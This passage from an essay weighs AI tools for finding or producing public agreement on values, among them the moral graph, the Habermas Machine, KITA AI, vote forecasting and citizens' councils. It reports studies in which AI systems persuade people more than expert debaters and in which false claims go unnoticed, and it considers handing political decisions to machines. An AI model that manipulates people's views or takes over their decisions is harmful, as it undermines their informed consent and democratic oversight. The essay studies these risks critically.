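OpenAI has since done similar work, which it calls collective alignment. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Their views largely matched its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants, and OpenAI changed parts of the document where they did not. OpenAI was also looking for existing agreement, in this case between the public and its own rules. It wrote those rules and decided which of the public's objections to act on, so in Baum's terms it kept control of measurement and aggregation.

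### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues, with support from an earlier OpenAI programme, tried to find the reasons behind people's slogans. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6th had used.

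1. *Interview.* A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked each participant what a good answer should pay attention to. If she replied with a slogan, it asked what lay behind it, or what she had paid attention to in a similar choice of her own.
2. *Values card.* The chatbot summarised her reasons on a card, leaving out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. She could edit the card until she was satisfied.
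3. *Comparison.* GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. *Graph.* Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. *Ranking.* They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages.

PageRank passes support from each value to the values people judge wiser. Suppose most people judge value B wiser than value A, and a smaller number who have compared B with value C judge C wiser still. C then receives some of B's support. An ordinary vote might have chosen B, because fewer people had thought of C. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, rather than holding a vote.

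The result was a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a values card, and 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. The researchers also showed participants where their values had ended up in the graph, and 89% thought the position was fair. They report that participants with very different politics agreed about most of the arrows. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found no way to resolve a conflict between two values and left it out of the graph.

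These figures are impressive for such divisive questions, but the stories make them hard to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been responding to a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They could measure it by writing equally persuasive stories for each direction of change and comparing how often people said yes.

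Participants were as likely to choose values from the other two questions (38.3% of the time) as values from their own question (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values apply to new situations. But the software had selected values that resembled the participant's own, which would make them more appealing whichever question they came from. The values may also have been too general to be much use for any one question.

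The researchers also hoped to use the graph to identify expertise without anyone appointing the experts. They found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about thirteen of them (22%). Its PageRank position rose as the researchers added more people's judgments, while its position in a simple vote count fell slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

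The most serious doubt about the interviews is that they filter out moral beliefs. Some participants began by saying that abortion is murder. After the interview, people who had wanted the chatbot to answer "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might have a card about helping the girl find mentors with more life experience. They presumably did care about that, and participants whose first replies were slogans were as likely as anyone else to say that their values expressed what they cared about. But someone who believes that abortion kills a person has a belief about what is right, as well as a habit of attending to certain things. The card drops the belief, which is the part other participants would have rejected. A realist would add that the belief is either true or false, and that leaving it out does not help anyone find out which.

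Some of the agreement in the moral graph already existed, and the process helped produce the rest. The interviews may well have uncovered concerns that people on both sides already had, but participants formed their judgments about which values were wiser only when they responded to stories GPT-4 had written.

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, and the follow-up so far is mainly an argument. All three designers of the moral graph contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for companies, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, to use richer descriptions of what people value. The paper objects that a record of choices does not show why people made them, as with the shopkeepers who close on Sunday for different reasons. Written principles have a different weakness, since "be helpful" does not settle whether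 to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

These criticisms are persuasive, but Edelman and colleagues describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical" and report no new trial. They suggest that AI representatives could one day use something like a moral graph to respond to new situations faster than anyone could hold a poll. The representatives would be predicting what people would endorse, which Buchanan thought impossible before people had chosen. Even if he was wrong, the 2024 study did not test whether a graph can predict what people will accept on a new question.

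### Statements that nobody had written

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question about public policy. A language model then drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to pick a winner through a voting rule based on head-to-head contests. The members write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system uses them to revise it.

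According to *EJAI* (2026), a paper about AI and disputes over data centres, the experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. In one comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a person acting as mediator 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together during the exercise, and the researchers found similar results in an online assembly representative of the British population.

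A 56% preference for the machine's statements is a modest advantage, though it matters if the machine can serve thousands of groups that would otherwise have no mediator. The participants never talked to one another, so they missed much of what seems to have changed minds in Dallas. They might also have liked the machine's statements because they were well written, which would help explain the preference but not why the participants' own opinions changed.

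The machine's critics and designers disagree about whether it favours the majority. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe it as moving towards the majority's point of view. Tessler and colleagues report that successful statements respected the majority but also included dissenting opinions. Both could be true, since a statement can mention the minority's worry and still recommend what the majority wanted. To find out, researchers would have to ask the people who began in the minority whether they thought the final statement met their objection.

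The Habermas Machine clearly helped to produce agreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already taken from AI that writes the agreement for them, and warns that the second kind may replace deliberation instead of supporting it. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because publishing an existing agreement can create more of it, as the husbands in Riyadh showed. The paper also cites a study by Braley and colleagues in which simply showing people accurate pictures of public opinion increased agreement between political parties.

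It is fine for a machine to produce agreement, as human mediators do. Suppose the machine's proposal were that the town's shops may open on Sunday as long as no employee is required to work that day, and almost everyone accepted it. The town would have a good compromise, but the council could not truthfully report that the inhabitants had thought this all along, because nobody had thought of it before.

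### Helping people talk to each other

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more recent experiment that kept the machine out of the discussion. The researchers, who include one of the designers of the Habermas Machine, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies by text message: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

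Before the discussion, everyone spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. In 128 groups, each member talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how someone on the other side might think. In 132 groups, members answered similar questions in writing on their own. Members of the other 131 groups watched an unrelated video.

Groups that used the chatbot first had better discussions, scored on giving reasons, respecting other people's arguments and looking for common ground. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the task made little difference in the other 88.

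The same language model guided the reflection and did the scoring, so it might have favoured people who had picked up its way of talking. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, and they report that the scores were reliable. Scores from human judges who did not know which groups had used the chatbot would make the result more convincing.

In every condition, discussion brought group members' opinions closer together. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot condition, 0.45 in the writing condition and 0.37 in the video condition. Li and colleagues suggest that reflection with the chatbot may prepare people to build deeper consensus, but their tests show only that the gap shrank within each condition, not that it shrank more in one than in another.

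The chatbot also didn't make people change their minds more overall. Ratings moved by an average of 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video. The chatbot did affect when people changed their ratings. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to it did so, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, who then changed more during the discussion. So the discussions helped produce some agreement, while the chatbot mainly improved the quality of the conversation.

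*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) criticises researchers who count a chatbot as successful when it moves people towards the middle of an opinion scale, since extreme opinions are only part of the problem. An abolitionist who moved to the middle of a scale on slavery in 1850 would have reduced the disagreement but made a moral mistake.

A British trial is testing whether technology can connect small discussions with a larger public. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an article by Demos, a think tank that helps run the trial, describes its start in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions. Later, the wider public would comment on the group's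 ideas, and the group would meet again to reach conclusions.

The organisers ran some discussions without a human facilitator, while the software nudged people who had not spoken. Depending on the session, between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views. But some tables sat in silence at first, and one participant noticed two people who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. The figures therefore do not show that software can replace a facilitator, and Demos says the question is still open.

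The Camden trial separates finding agreement from producing it. The first stage collected residents' existing priorities, and the sessions gave 41 people a chance to form new ones together. The next stage goes back to the wider public to test whether people who missed the discussion accept its outcome. That stage was still under way when Demos described the trial in January 2026, so its article does not include the result.

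### Reporting the disagreement

Some designers no longer aim for agreement. *EJAI* describes a system for disputes over data centres. The system gives two simulated people with different outlooks the same evidence, and one responds to the other. It then presents their positions side by side and leaves the judgment to the public.

KITA AI, which researchers at the United Nations University and elsewhere built for policymakers, does something similar on a larger scale. A language model proposes a list of people whom a policy would affect and gives each a background and a set of values. These simulated people make proposals and object to one another's. The system treats unanswered objections as conceded and keeps only the proposals that withstand the arguments against them. It then reports how the proposals look under several ethical theories and the UN's development goals. If the simulated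 people can't agree, it reports the disagreement and the reasons for it.

This avoids a weakness of the Polis method, which tends to overlook what people disagree about. A council deciding on a Sunday by-law needs to know that shop assistants and religious shopkeepers want different things, and a bland statement about fairness would hide that.

But KITA AI neither finds agreement among people nor helps them produce it, because no people take part in its debates. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say its results are not a consultation with the population. Its simulated people may also exaggerate the differences between groups, as simulated people did in Chen and colleagues' tests, so even a lively, well-argued debate could be about disagreements that real people don't have.

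The list of characters matters most, as Baum's point about standing suggests. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the later stages cannot recover a missing viewpoint. If the model gives the town a vicar, a shop assistant and a supermarket manager, but no shopkeeper who already closes on Saturday, her objection may never come up. The council could still use the simulated debate to decide whom to invite to a meeting, if it also announced the meeting in the newspaper so that people not on the list could come.

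## Whether knowing what people value settles what should be done

Suppose the council calls a referendum on the by-law that would let each shop owner choose a closing day, and a company offers to predict the result so that the council need not hold the vote. The company's machine has correctly predicted the exact vote count in every local referendum for ten years. It now predicts that the by-law will pass by 58 votes to 42. The council could skip the ballot, adopt the by-law and spend the money saved on the library.

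*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) discusses a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a supercomputer called Multivac briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country.

A realist who treats votes as evidence would lose almost nothing if the town skipped the ballot, since an exact forecast provides the same evidence a few weeks earlier. But neither would settle whether the by-law is fair, because 58 people can be wrong about that.

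For a conventionalist, the forecast comes closer to an answer, but it still describes how people would vote in private, not what the town does or has agreed to. A practice of obeying referendums gives authority only to referendums that have taken place. Similarly, a perfect forecast of a vote in Parliament is not a statute, because British courts do not treat forecasts as law. If the town adopted a practice of obeying forecasts instead, the machine's figure would settle the matter.

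A constructivist would ask how the 58 came to their view. If many of them have never heard from a shop assistant who wants to keep her Sundays free, they reached their agreement under the wrong conditions, even though the forecast describes it accurately. The constructivist might be more interested in a machine that predicted how the town would vote if people were better informed.

### Predicting an informed vote

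In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) proposes something close to this. Everyone votes, answers a short quiz about politics and gives details such as age, income and religion. A statistical model estimates how people's votes vary with their quiz scores and backgrounds. It then estimates how each person would have voted with a perfect score and the same background, and these estimates decide the result.

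He illustrates the method with a survey of 2,194 people in Britain, of whom 49.4% had supported staying in the European Union in 2016. The model estimated that support would have been 54.5% if everyone had scored perfectly on six questions. Remain lost the actual referendum with 48.1% of the vote.

One objection to John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes is that they might share the biases of the wealthy. Ahlstrom-Vij wants to avoid this objection, and his scheme lets everybody vote. But the model estimates a person's informed vote from her background, not from how she voted. Two women with the same background would count the same, even if one had voted Leave and the other Remain. A Leave voter who had answered every question correctly could still count mostly as support for Remain.

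She could reasonably object to that, and Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that a political arrangement is not legitimate if people can reasonably object to it. People who do well on political quizzes may also differ from their neighbours in ways the model doesn't measure, so knowledge may not explain all of the extra support for Remain.

### Authority from taking part

Some philosophers think a vote has authority because people took part in it, not only because it shows what they want. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice still need common laws, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano adds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, as they can when everyone has an equal vote.

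A shopkeeper who loses a referendum by 58 to 42 can watch the count and know that her ballot had the same weight as the mayor's. If a language model produces the same figures instead of a vote, she has to take the company's word for them. Revel and Pénigaud argue that people cannot give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand, and that nobody can hold a language model to account, because it can produce plausible reasons for almost any result. The model's good record also comes from forecasting referendums that people held. If the town stopped holding them, nobody could tell whether the forecasts were still right.

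Even if everyone could check the machine's calculations, its forecast of a vote would not, on this view, replace the vote. A man who knows that his friend would lend him her car still has to ask before he drives it away, because knowing what she would say does not usually make it all right to take the car without her permission. Voting, like giving permission, is something people do, and a forecast only predicts that they would do it.

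This argument is good but limited, because people sometimes act on a friend's likely wishes when the matter is small or urgent. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, also doubts that equality rules out government by machine. A king's power places him above his subjects, but a machine is not a member of society and would not demand social privileges, though the company that owns it might. He also considers the argument that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, but thinks many might accept that in return for much less injustice. In a 2021 survey he cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

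### Fair and likely to be right

David Estlund thinks that fairness cannot fully explain why votes have authority, because tossing a coin is fair too. He argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some of democracy's value comes from applying intelligence to political questions. On his view, a democratic decision has authority because the procedure is fair and tends to produce the right answer more often than chance would. The procedure must also do better than any other that all reasonable citizens could accept. A mistaken law can still bind people, as a mistaken jury verdict does.

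A simpler reply is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, tends to pick what most people think best. But neither this nor the earlier explanation shows what is wrong with skipping the referendum. An exact forecast picks the same option as the vote would, so the choice is just as likely to be right and just as popular.

Estlund could say instead that reasonable citizens need not accept a machine they can't inspect. He rejects rule by experts on similar grounds, because even if some people know best, others can reasonably disagree about who those people are.

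A machine that made better decisions than voters would be a harder case. Estlund argues that people can have a duty to obey even if they never agreed to, when refusing to agree would be wrong. After a plane crash, for example, a passenger should follow a flight attendant's orders to help the injured. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this reasoning would bind people to whichever procedure best solves the moral problem, democratic or not. Lechterman likewise says that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have a duty to hand power to a machine that reliably produced better results. To resist this, Estlund must appeal to what reasonable citizens can accept, which brings his view closer to Waldron's and Christiano's.

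### People who never vote

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that many people don't vote anyway. About 12% of eligible people (1,703 of 14,310) took part in a vote on a public budget in the Swiss town of Aarau. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports research in which AI stood in for such absentees, using more than 50,000 simulated voters across 363 budget votes and national elections. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) suggests that if AI could model people's beliefs accurately, there could in theory be an "election" for every decision. A blog post, *do we want to be able to predict an election result*, adds that a forecast covering the whole population might be more democratic than polling stations, which exclude some people.

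Suppose only 60 of the town's 100 inhabitants vote, and the by-law fails by 33 to 27. According to the machine, 28 of the 40 who didn't vote would have supported it and 12 would have opposed it, so it would have passed by 55 to 45 if everyone had voted. Some of the 40 were working in the shops on polling day, and others were caring for children or sick parents. People who think that authority comes from participation cannot easily dismiss this forecast, because these 40 did not participate in the actual vote.

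Some people abstain because they don't know enough and would rather leave the decision to others. Counting an AI-predicted vote for them would override that choice. The predictions would also be hard to check, since there are no ballots to compare them with. *Generative AI voting* (2024) accepts that AI cannot replicate how people decide their vote, which depends on their experiences and personal choices. It proposes a fairer voting method, which it finds more resistant to the models' biases. That may limit the damage from wrong predictions, but it does not give a say to the people who didn't vote.

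The council could use the forecast to help people take part, rather than counting it as forty votes. If the machine predicts that absentees would have reversed the result, the council could hold another vote with longer hours and take ballots to people who can't leave home. It could also ask the shop assistants who commute from the next village what they think, although they have no vote.

### Forecasts that change the vote

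If the company publishes its forecast before the referendum, people may react to it. Suppose 40 inhabitants firmly support the by-law, 30 firmly oppose it, and the other 30 will vote with whichever side they expect to win.

| Published forecast | Votes for | Votes against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The by-law passes, 70 to 30 | 70 | 30 |
| The by-law fails, 60 to 40 | 40 | 60 |

Both forecasts would be exactly right, so the company could choose the result and keep its perfect record. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can often find a figure that comes true once she publishes it. There may be more than one such figure, as in the table.

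Reports of people's values can have the same effect without any vote. The married men in Riyadh changed what they did after researchers told them what the other men in the room privately thought. In the town, an honest report that most people don't mind Sunday opening might stop some of the scolding. A summary based on letters to the newspaper could do the opposite by persuading more people that their neighbours object. If those people then wrote letters too, the next summary would repeat the mistake with more apparent evidence for it.

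Revel and Pénigaud point out that pollsters also influence opinion by choosing which questions to ask. They think there is no single collective will for a machine to find, so they recommend using its reports to help people understand one another rather than as binding decisions.

A report that changes people's values isn't necessarily bad. In Riyadh, the true figure let some men act on views they already held. But the thirty inhabitants who follow the majority learn only that the by-law is popular. One way to tell these cases apart would be to explain to people afterwards how the report had affected them and ask whether they still stood by their new view.

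### Interviews that change the answer

A system can also influence people while asking what they value. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how much AI can change people's opinions when it tries, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again.

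The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. When the researchers limited them to short messages at human speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

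Five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

The researchers had told the AI to persuade, so these results show how persuasive it can be, not what happens when it only asks about people's values. But systems that ask about values often do more than collect answers. Revel and Pénigaud themselves propose a system that would also offer people contrary facts and other people's stories. In Li and colleagues' experiment on group discussions, even a chatbot that mainly asked questions led some people to change their ratings.

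People may also fail to notice when an interviewer misleads them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

A council that interviewed residents by chatbot could measure this influence by giving a randomly chosen half of them an ordinary questionnaire instead. If the two halves gave different answers, the interview probably affected the answers. That could be because it helped people think, so the council should also ask both groups again some months later, and it should not hold the vote on the evening of the interviews.

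### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. In their view, each system should follow norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does, which includes admitting when it doesn't know what someone wants, leaving hard choices to that person and refusing to harm others on their behalf.

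One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give is that what people prefer is often a different question from the one that matters. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. That doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write them, since the copyright holders have a claim too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those holders might have a veto. They also observe that when developers ask raters which of two answers is less harmful, the raters are applying a standard, not reporting what they personally want.

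Their other main reason is practical. A single system that served humanity's combined preferences would have to compare how strongly billions of people feel and plan for all of them at once, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. People who could never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes may still agree on how a car should behave at a junction.

This is convincing for jobs with clear limits. But the norms of a role are social facts, and those norms can be bad. In a slave society, a good assistant to a plantation owner would keep careful records of how much each slave had picked. Knowing what the role requires does not show that anyone should do it, much as we would expect from Moore's question.

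Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. If people can't agree, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, or letting each group run its own system where this does little harm to others. The first suggestion brings back the problem of the skipped referendum, because somebody has to predict what people would agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair negotiation would need new political institutions. For now, AI companies largely write the norms for their own chatbots.

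### A council to choose the norms

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes one such institution for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected people, meant to be representative of the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the chosen constitutions, but they would then lose access to federal contracts that required them.

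This would give the public more power than the projects in the last section, in which companies decided what to do with the public's views. Members would also study the subject before making a real choice. Polls could not replace this process because they give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals, as Frazier notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026).

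But the council would choose constitutions without drafting them, so the outcome would depend heavily on who wrote the drafts. AI companies have the staff to write good ones, and experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing. Revel and Pénigaud say that citizens' assemblies have generally struggled to redefine the questions that organisers give them. They add that typically only about 8% to 13% of the people invited accept, so those who serve may be unusual. Even a perfectly random council of 100 would have a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that is 1% of the population. Choosing three constitutions leaves some room for disagreement, but each company could adopt whichever suited it best.

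The other 300 million or so Americans would have an equal chance of selection instead of an equal vote. That still visibly treats them as equals, since a lottery is easy to check. People in other countries would have no chance of selection, even though they use the same models.

### Machines that look for moral truth

A realist may say that all these methods, however fair, can only establish what people think, and might want a machine to look for stance-independent moral truth instead. Worley (2018), in *Aligned AI May Depend on Moral Facts*, suggested that a machine meant to serve everyone might need moral facts to decide between people whose values conflict. In the comments, he retreated to the weaker claim that the machine's designers must make some moral assumptions. A reader added that people may be unable to know moral facts even if they exist, in which case designers would end up relying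 on preferences.

Lechterman imagines such a ruler, a machine that would read everything ever digitised and then follow its own judgment about justice. It would know about the biases in what it read because it would also have read the critics of those biases.

A model trained on human text starts from human moral opinions, so Street's argument about evolution applies to it too. It would be testing people's value judgments against others with the same origins. But people have never done this very thoroughly. The model could compare a principle with thousands of cases, or find a good argument that everyone ignored because a servant had made it. It could also work out many of the nonmoral facts on which moral disputes depend. Unlike many of slavery's defenders, it would not profit from slavery, though the company that trained it might have its own interests.

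People could check much of this work by looking up the facts, testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises and reading the forgotten argument for themselves. The moral judgments from which the machine starts are harder to check, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare them with.

Researchers could use history to test whether a model's way of reasoning corrects moral errors. They could train a model only on text from before 1700, if there were enough of it, and ask it about slavery. If its answers opposed slavery more clearly than most of its sources did, this would be some evidence that its reasoning corrects such errors. However, a few of the sources would already condemn slavery, such as the protest that Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote in 1688. The researchers would also be judging the answers by present-day opinion. A realist who is sure that slavery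 is wrong can accept that, but a sceptic will say the model merely predicted which way opinion was moving. The test would be least helpful when a model's answer contradicted the views of everyone now alive, although that is where a real moral discovery would matter most.

Agreement between several models would add little evidence, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A machine's success in convincing people would not show that it was right either, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

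Suppose a machine tells the council that the by-law is unjust because shop assistants with children at school would lose the one day the family has together. The council can ask the assistants whether this is true and then discuss whether it is a good objection. If the machine said only that the by-law was unjust, and nobody could follow its reasons, the council would have to decide whether to trust it. People can reasonably trust a weather forecaster whose methods they don't understand if she has been right about the last hundred storms. The council could not come to trust a machine about justice like this, because the town has no independent way to check how often it has been right.
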